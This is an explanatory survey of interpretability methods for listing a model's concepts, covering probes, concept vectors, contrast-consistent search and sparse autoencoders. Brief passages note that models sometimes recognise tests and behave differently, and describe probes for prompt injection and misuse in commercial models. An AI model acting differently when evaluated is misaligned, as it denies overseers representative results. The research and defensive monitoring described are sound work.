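# Using Interpretability Tools to Catalogue What an AI Model Knows

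## What a catalogue of a model's knowledge would contain

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Its developers choose the training procedure and the data but not what the network learns, and the result is many billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. It might eventually let researchers compile a catalogue, meaning a list of what a model represents with a name for each entry, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

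Developers usually find out what a model knows by giving it exam questions, coding tasks and dangerous requests and scoring the answers. This takes few resources and works at scale, but it covers only what somebody thought to ask about. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They also note that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a thorough set of questions may draw unrepresentative answers.

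A list read from inside the network could help with both problems. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that if researchers could enumerate every basic unit of representation in a network, they could begin to make claims about what the network does not contain, and could look for "unknown unknowns", hazards nobody had thought to test for. The list would have to be complete to show that something was absent, though a list with half its entries missing might still turn up surprises.

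### Concepts, facts and skills

A concept is a category that the model can recognise across different contexts. For example, the model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge if it treats the name, the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and their equivalents in other languages as referring to the same thing. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that it need not match any category people have a word for. A fact is a specific association, such as Paris being the capital of France. A skill is a procedure that the model can carry out, such as adding two numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

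*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes a similar division into three tiers: concepts, factual connections between them, and, at the top, compact principles that replace memorised cases. The top tier is narrower than "skill" as used here, which also covers procedures that a model carries out with a patchwork of shortcuts.

A complete list of a model's concepts would not show which facts it knows, because the same concepts can form different propositions. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the full proposition would not show how the system holds it, which might be as a goal, as a description of the world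 or as a supposition for the sake of argument. Chalmers also distinguishes judgements that are active at a given moment from standing beliefs, such as a belief about Paris that a person keeps while asleep. In a neural network, the active judgements would be in the numbers it computes for the current text, and the standing beliefs would be in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Someone who watches the network process a sample of text will therefore see only the standing knowledge that the sample activates.

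The word "knows" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, a model knows something if its internal state represents it. The model may also be able to state the information when asked, or to act on it, for instance by using the fact about Paris while planning a train journey. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might represent that a compound is toxic and decline to say so, or recite the rules of long division and then get the division wrong. Representing a behaviour also differs from engaging in it. A model would have trouble following most detective novels without a representation of lying, so having one doesn't show that the model lies. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found representations of deception inside a commercial model and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different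 things.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose one has to continue the sentence "The boat drifted to the bank near the capital of France," where a good next word is "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

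The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. At the position of "bank", attention can bring in information from "boat" and "drifted", and this tips the interpretation towards the riverside. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

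vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, ideally with a high score for "Paris".

The MLP block works in three steps. First, it multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights to produce a much longer list of numbers. Second, it applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. In the original transformer, this function turned negative values into zero. Third, it multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. Each number in the long middle list is the output of one neuron. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the incoming vector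 and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its response. Barez and colleagues describe factual recall as a frequent job of MLP blocks, so the association between France and Paris is probably stored largely in those weights, although attention has to carry the relevant information to where the model needs it.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same. Most tools that might produce a catalogue work on activations, and some work directly on the weights.

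### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

A concept such as "riverside" may not have its own coordinate in the activation. In MLP blocks, individual neurons sometimes correspond roughly to single concepts, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that appear unrelated. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect concepts to match coordinates, because nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues explain for spaces of this kind, one could transform the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have an identical model.

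The linear representation hypothesis is a more flexible guess. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may run across all the coordinates at once, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should carry, all together, that the text is about tennis, that it mentions each of the two players, that the match was a final, that it took place in England and that the result was lopsided. In symbols,

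activation ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where a₁ is the direction for one concept and z₁ is how strongly that concept is present. For any given text almost all the z values are zero. To measure a concept, one projects the activation onto its direction. If the hypothesis holds, compiling a catalogue becomes a definite task: find the directions and name them. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of candidate directions from activations alone, are the best-known attempt to do this.

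Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent everything they use as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some things that way. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version allows for such exceptions, but Lee and colleagues complain that this makes it too hard to refute, since a failure for one concept at one layer of one model does not contradict it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes revising the hypothesis so that a single unit of representation can have several dimensions. A tool that looks only for single directions could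 then list parts of the weekday circle without identifying the whole.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but a model with a few thousand dimensions presumably has to represent far more than a few thousand concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This would gain very little in two or three dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions that fit, with every pair within some small fixed tolerance of a right angle, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

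Even directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular. The typical overlap between two of them (the cosine of the angle between them) is proportional to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, a scaling that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) relies on to build artificial test data. In 4,096 dimensions the overlap is about 1/64, or roughly one degree from perpendicular. Some overlap is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the Welch bound, a classical result that n directions in d dimensions must include at least one pair with an overlap of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is also about 1/64.

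Overlap between directions causes what researchers call interference, and a small example from Shi and colleagues shows when it matters. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, one each for concepts A, B and C. If only A is present, at strength 1, then measuring along A gives 1 and measuring along B or C gives −½. Treating negative readings as zero recovers the right answer exactly. But if all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were present. So this method works only when few concepts are active together. Language seems to meet that condition most of the time. For example, a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics as well.

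Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be to represent m possible concepts when at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If a simple projection has to recover every concept, the required width rises to nearly k² log m, and adding a threshold to the projection does not help much. Either way, m can be exponentially large compared with the width. The gap between the two requirements is a problem for cataloguing, because an activation can contain a concept that the simple readouts used by most tools cannot recover.

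Barez and colleagues class both ideas as hypotheses without rigorous proof. We would expect superposition to produce polysemantic neurons, but such neurons are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular concept directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Some researchers now doubt that superposition is as widespread as the field has assumed.

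### Four demands on a catalogue

Before relying on a million-entry catalogue of a model's knowledge, a developer would want to know that the method found the entries without starting from a list, that few are missing, that their names are correct, and how each one affects what the model does.

Requiring that the catalogue not start from a prior list rules out some very useful tools. Shi and colleagues distinguish probes, which test whether a property named in advance can be read from the activations, from dictionaries, which an algorithm learns from unlabelled data. A probe for nerve agents helps only a developer who is already worried about nerve agents. The difference is partly one of degree, because an algorithm that needs no labels still needs text to run the model on, and somebody chooses that text. A concept that the chosen text never evokes will leave no trace in the activations.

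Omissions are hard to count because nobody knows how many entries a complete catalogue would have. Peng and colleagues treat the true number of units as unknown and probably very large. Researchers can measure how much of each activation the listed entries fail to reproduce, but the remainder might be noise or thousands of rare concepts, and a safety team may care most about the rare ones. Any claim that a model lacks some piece of knowledge depends more on the catalogue being complete than on it meeting the other demands.

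Each entry also needs a name. An algorithm returns directions, and a person or, more often now, another language model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels can easily be too narrow or too broad. Beckmann and Queloz observe that an entry that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might really be an entry for bridges or for famous landmarks. The only way to find out is to check what else activates it. Some entries may have no good name at all, if models use units of information that people do not. A wrong label is arguably worse than a gap, since a reader has no particular reason to distrust it.

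Finally, an entry can be real and correctly named but have no effect on what the model does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a unit on six levels. The lowest is that the information is present in the activations. Near the top is evidence that changing the unit changes behaviour through the pathway the researchers proposed, and above that is an account that correctly predicts results it was not fitted to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between recovering a structure, describing it correctly, identifying the computation the model really uses, and being useful for some task. Success at one does not imply success at another. The paper describes how editing an activation can change a model's answer through a route that is normally inactive. The experimenter has then found a way to control the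 model without learning how it ordinarily reaches that answer. Researchers can also make the opposite error and dismiss a unit that the model does use, because switching it off may change nothing if a second pathway does the same work.

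## Searching for concepts named in advance

The most direct way to find out whether a network represents a concept is to collect examples of it and check whether anything inside the network responds to them. The first methods for reading concepts out of networks worked this way, so none of them could build a catalogue without starting from a list of concepts. They still matter because developers now run methods derived from them on commercial models, and because later tools have several of the same problems.

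### Matching units to labelled images

Much of the early work was on convolutional networks, which classify images. A layer of such a network slides a set of small filters across the picture. Each filter, or unit, produces one number for every position, so its output is a coarse map of where it responds. If a unit's map is high over lamps and low everywhere else, the unit presumably detects lamps.

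Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this comparison. They merged five collections of labelled pictures into one, called Broden, with nearly 1,200 concepts ranging from scenes and objects down to textures and 11 basic colours. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept. The method runs every picture through the network and finds, for each unit, the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the picture, keeps the region above that level, and measures how well this region matches the labelled region for each concept:

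overlap score = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them,

with both counts summed over the whole collection. This ratio is called intersection over union. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has a million pixels, so the unit's region is 5,000 pixels. If people labelled 8,000 pixels as airplane and 1,000 of those fall inside the unit's region, the two regions together cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the score is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.083. The unit passes as an airplane detector, although four fifths of its region lies on something else. The cutoff can also be too strict. If sky covered 150,000 of the pixels, no unit could pass as a sky detector, since even a region entirely on sky would score only 5,000/150,000, or 0.033. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes how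 many detectors they count but not how networks rank. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for listing what any one network detects.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels against human judgement in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. People first decided which units had a recognisable meaning, and then whether the automatic label described that meaning.

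| AlexNet trained on places | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units people could interpret | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – parts, materials and scenes | 0 | 6 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Automatic labels people accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

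Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the later ones. Even in the last of these layers, when people could interpret a unit themselves, they rejected its automatic label more than a quarter of the time. ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The training task also mattered. For example, a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

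Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the exercise on VGG-16 with a list of 1,825 concepts, and used a second network instead of people to mark the regions. The 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detects airplanes, although the training data had labels only for scenes, such as airfields and hangars. The network also uses these units to recognise scenes. Switching off the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut its accuracy on that category from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing would give 50%.

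Those 93 matches are about 5% of the list, but the layer may also represent concepts from the other 95%. In an experiment from the 2017 work, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the next layer is adjusted to match. This was good evidence that training aligns some concepts with individual units, which many researchers had doubted. It also means that Network Dissection can miss most of the concepts it would otherwise have found, just because they lie along other directions.

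### From a fixed list to open vocabulary

The other obvious weakness is the limited list of concepts. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that responds to an ordinary concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it, and adding a concept means paying people to mark it out pixel by pixel.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for marked pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can score how well any word fits any picture. CLIP first scores every picture in an unlabelled collection against every word in a long list, normally the 20,000 most common English words. The method then records how strongly a unit responds to each picture and labels the unit with the word whose scores best match those responses, giving most weight to the pictures that activate the unit strongly. Labelling five layers of a ResNet took under four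 minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

The method can name concepts that the pictures do not show. Oikarinen and Weng used a collection with no photographs of dogs or birds and got the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. This works because a heron unit responds weakly to pictures of anything slightly heron-like, and CLIP gives those pictures slightly higher scores for "heron".

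The method still works much better when its vocabulary contains the correct name, as tests on a network's final layer show. Each unit there has a known correct name, the category it stands for. When Oikarinen and Weng gave the method the 1,000 category names to choose from, it picked exactly the right one about 95% of the time, and its labels scored 0.97 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the true names. The score fell to 0.53 with a list of 20,000 common words, and to 0.42 with only 3,000. CLIP's knowledge also limits the method, and Oikarinen and Weng expect poor results on specialised material such as astronomical images. MILAN, a method from the same period, needed no list because it used a model trained to write captions for the pictures that activate a unit most, but its descriptions were often too generic. More recent tools have language models write the descriptions.

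Among 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's labels were a good match for 65.5%. Some of the rest may have had a clear meaning that the method missed, and others may have had no single meaning. For years the standard example of units with no single meaning was the last layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), where early researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons. Many of these researchers took this as evidence of superposition.

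In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this reading was wrong. Cammarata, one of the researchers who had first studied the network, retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The result held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Smaller versions used broader categories rather than packing unrelated concepts together as superposition would predict. For example, they had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

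This is strong evidence that the mess in InceptionV1 came from its design. However, "easy to interpret" is a looser standard than an overlap score, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Improvements in training don't always help, either. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. If neurons in other networks do prove easy to interpret, researchers could build a catalogue by describing each neuron in turn, without a list of concepts. Whether this extends to language models is a separate question. Looking up named concepts would still be unreliable, since a search for sports cars in a small network might find no match even if the network recognises them as cars.

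### Concept vectors

A combination of units may represent a concept even when no single unit does. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method for finding such a combination and then testing whether it affects the network's decisions.

Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. We collect a set of pictures of striped things (a few dozen may be enough) and a set of random pictures. We run both sets through the network and record the activation a at one layer for each picture. Then we fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets, by finding a weight vector w and a number b such that w·a + b is positive for striped pictures and negative for random ones. The boundary is the flat surface where w·a + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to it. We scale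 w to length 1 to get v, the concept activation vector for stripes.

Next we take photographs of zebras. For each one, we calculate whether the network's zebra score h would rise or fall if we pushed the activation a very small distance in the direction of v. This is the directional derivative,

S = ∇h · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9.

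Any set of pictures will produce a vector, even a set with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random comparison set each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a vector for dots that had seemed important for recognising zebras.

In two widely used classifiers, the method confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found associations that the developers presumably hadn't intended, such as a strong influence of the concept "female" on the category "apron". In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, it showed that the mildest grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more serious grade, which was consistent with the model's tendency to grade mild cases too high. None of these concepts was among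 the networks' output categories, and anyone with a search engine can add another concept to the test in minutes.

The vector may also not stand for the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how close they were to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, because the vector reflected what chief executives tend to wear.

### Probes and the risk of teaching them the answer

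The classifier inside TCAV is a linear probe, and the concept vector is the probe's weight vector. For language models, researchers usually write the probe in its logistic form,

p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. To build a probe that detects nouns, for example, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the activation at each word, and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for nouns and close to 0 for everything else. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe then does well on new sentences, this suggests that the model represents nouns.

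Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. If an activation preserves the word's identity, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn to attach any labels. They invented control tasks to measure this effect. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the model cannot have learned them, and a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

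A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. It scored 71.2% on the control task of predicting random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task, so accuracy alone would barely distinguish the two probes, but it also scored 92.8% on the control task, which left a selectivity of only 4.5. The linear probe's control score is high too, and probing a version of ELMo whose upper layers had random, untrained weights still gave 96.3% on the real task. Guessing a word's part of speech is mostly a matter of knowing which word it is.

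Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to encode more. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe was using it there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to how the control task was built. In real language, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison.

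Researchers still use the idea and now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

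### Probes in commercial models

Linear probes use activations that the model already computes, so running them adds almost no computation. This has made probes one of the few interpretability tools in routine commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for detecting misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents linear probes that flag harmful content while the model is still writing it. Anthropic also uses probes to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read.

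The main difficulty is that a probe can be accurate on its own test data and still have learned something other than its name suggests. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs performed badly on long inputs after training on short ones, and they had to develop new designs. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), earlier injection probes scored 0.93–0.98 on held-out examples, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. But across six open models, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless cases built to resemble attacks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for harmful requests. The probes stayed accurate on later models derived from the one they were trained on, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees.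 But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the innocent requests that sounded harmful.

A control task with random labels would probably not catch this kind of error, because it tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary answers. Here the probe detects something the model does represent, such as alarming vocabulary, but the researcher has given it the wrong name. This may be tolerable in a filter that passes suspicious cases on to a more careful system, but it would put a false entry in a catalogue.

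### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes need someone to supply the right answers, which nobody can do for things a model knows and people do not. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

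It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activation for each. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. Then it trains a logistic probe that gives a probability of truth p⁺ for the first text and p⁻ for the second, by minimising

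[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, and it prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The most encouraging result was that CCS seemed to find what a model knew even when misleading prompts changed what it said. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

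Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get the best possible score on the formula without tracking truth. It can instead track any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for the even questions, and the reverse for the odd ones, both terms are zero for every question. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could produce these outputs, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

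In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes separated the two added words perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, neither of which uses a consistency condition, behaved much the same way. CCS had apparently been finding whatever stood out most in the activations, which in the original experiments happened to be the right answer.

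Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove distracting properties before the search. Researchers still test CCS as a baseline, as in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to remain, because a model also represents other people's beliefs, which are as consistent as its own.

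Adding labels helps only partly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that supervised truth probes carry over reasonably well to new kinds of question. But when a model answers honestly, the correct answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe trained on honest answers could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews experiments that separated the two by making models answer falsely. Probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes indicated the false one.

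### When a search finds nothing

A positive result from any of these methods can be labelled with the wrong concept, but better controls can often expose the mistake. Negative results are harder to interpret. If no unit matches a concept, or no probe can detect it, the network may lack the concept, or it may represent the concept at a different layer, across several units, or as part of a broader category. The examples may also have been badly chosen, or the information may be in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

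A more powerful probe can detect information that a weaker one misses, but it can also learn patterns that the model doesn't represent. When Hewitt and Liang tested for the grammatical links between words in a sentence, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one. But the stronger probe scored even higher on the random control task, at 93.0%, so its advantage on the real task could have come from its own capacity to learn.

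A search for named concepts produces no result, not even a negative one, for a concept that is not on the list. Ten thousand probes, one for each hazard a team of experts could think of, would find nothing in a model with no dangerous knowledge or in one whose dangerous knowledge was all of a kind the experts had not considered.

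## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study, without giving it a list of concepts. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and reconstructs each activation by adding up a few of them. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. If the linear representation hypothesis is roughly right, and only a few concepts are present at a time, then the directions that best reconstruct the activations in this way may well be the ones the model uses for its concepts. The training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few directions.

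### From activations to a dictionary

The first step is to run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations from one layer. Tens of millions of tokens may be enough for a small model, but large models need billions. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The text was 3 billion tokens long, about half the length of English Wikipedia, and the activations from a single layer filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Ten machines with eight graphics processors each could collect them in six hours.

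The SAE then processes the activations one by one. Let x be an activation, and suppose the dictionary has n features. The encoder, which is the first half of the SAE, calculates how strongly each feature i is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here eᵢ is a vector of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned number called a bias, and ReLU(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. If the bias is negative, x has to match eᵢ fairly well before the feature becomes active. For any given x, nearly all of the fᵢ should be exactly 0.

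The decoder, the second half, uses these strengths to build an approximation of x:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a learned vector that stays the same for every input. This is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, except that training now supplies the directions. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

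Training adjusts every eᵢ, bᵢ and dᵢ, along with c, to make the following loss as small as possible on average. This is the version that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖).

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is often called an L1 penalty and grows with the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the factors ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing x̂ by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

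An SAE is simple but can be very large. An activation in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 4,096 numbers, and a typical dictionary for one of its layers has about 65,000 features. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with 4,096 numbers, so a single layer's dictionary has more than 500 million learned numbers.

### Three features in two dimensions

The three directions at 120 degrees described earlier show what an SAE can and cannot recover. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Suppose training has found these directions, the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, and all the biases are zero.

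A single concept comes back exactly, as in the earlier example, because the ReLU sets the negative readings for the other two to 0.

If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, then x = d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2). The first reading is 1 − ½ = ½, because the second concept's direction points partly away from the first's. The second reading is also ½, and the third is −1, which becomes 0. The right two features are active, but at half their true strength, so x̂ is half of x. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but would make a single concept come back at strength 2. No choice of weights and biases gives the correct strengths for every concept on its own and every pair.

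This matters more when the concepts often occur together. If each of the three concepts appears independently in one token out of 100, two or more coincide in about 3 tokens out of 10,000, or roughly 1% of the tokens that contain any of them. If each appeared in half of all tokens, two or more would coincide in half of all tokens, and the SAE would usually be wrong.

Networks seem to make a similar trade-off in what they store. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

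The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. Describing x = d₁ + d₂ correctly takes two features at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ when the directions have length 1. With a fourth dictionary entry pointing along d₁ + d₂, the SAE could describe the same activation perfectly with a penalty of only λ. If the pair is common enough, adding an entry for the combination lowers the overall loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single feature for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

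### What the main variants change

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes the SAE underestimate a concept's strength. In the toy case with one concept present at strength 1, if the SAE assigns it strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE assigns 0.9 instead of 1, even though no other concept is present to interfere.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK design keeps the k largest readings for each activation, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This prevents shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ by trial and error. At the same sparsity, TopK rebuilt activations more accurately than the ReLU design, and its advantage grew with dictionary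 size.

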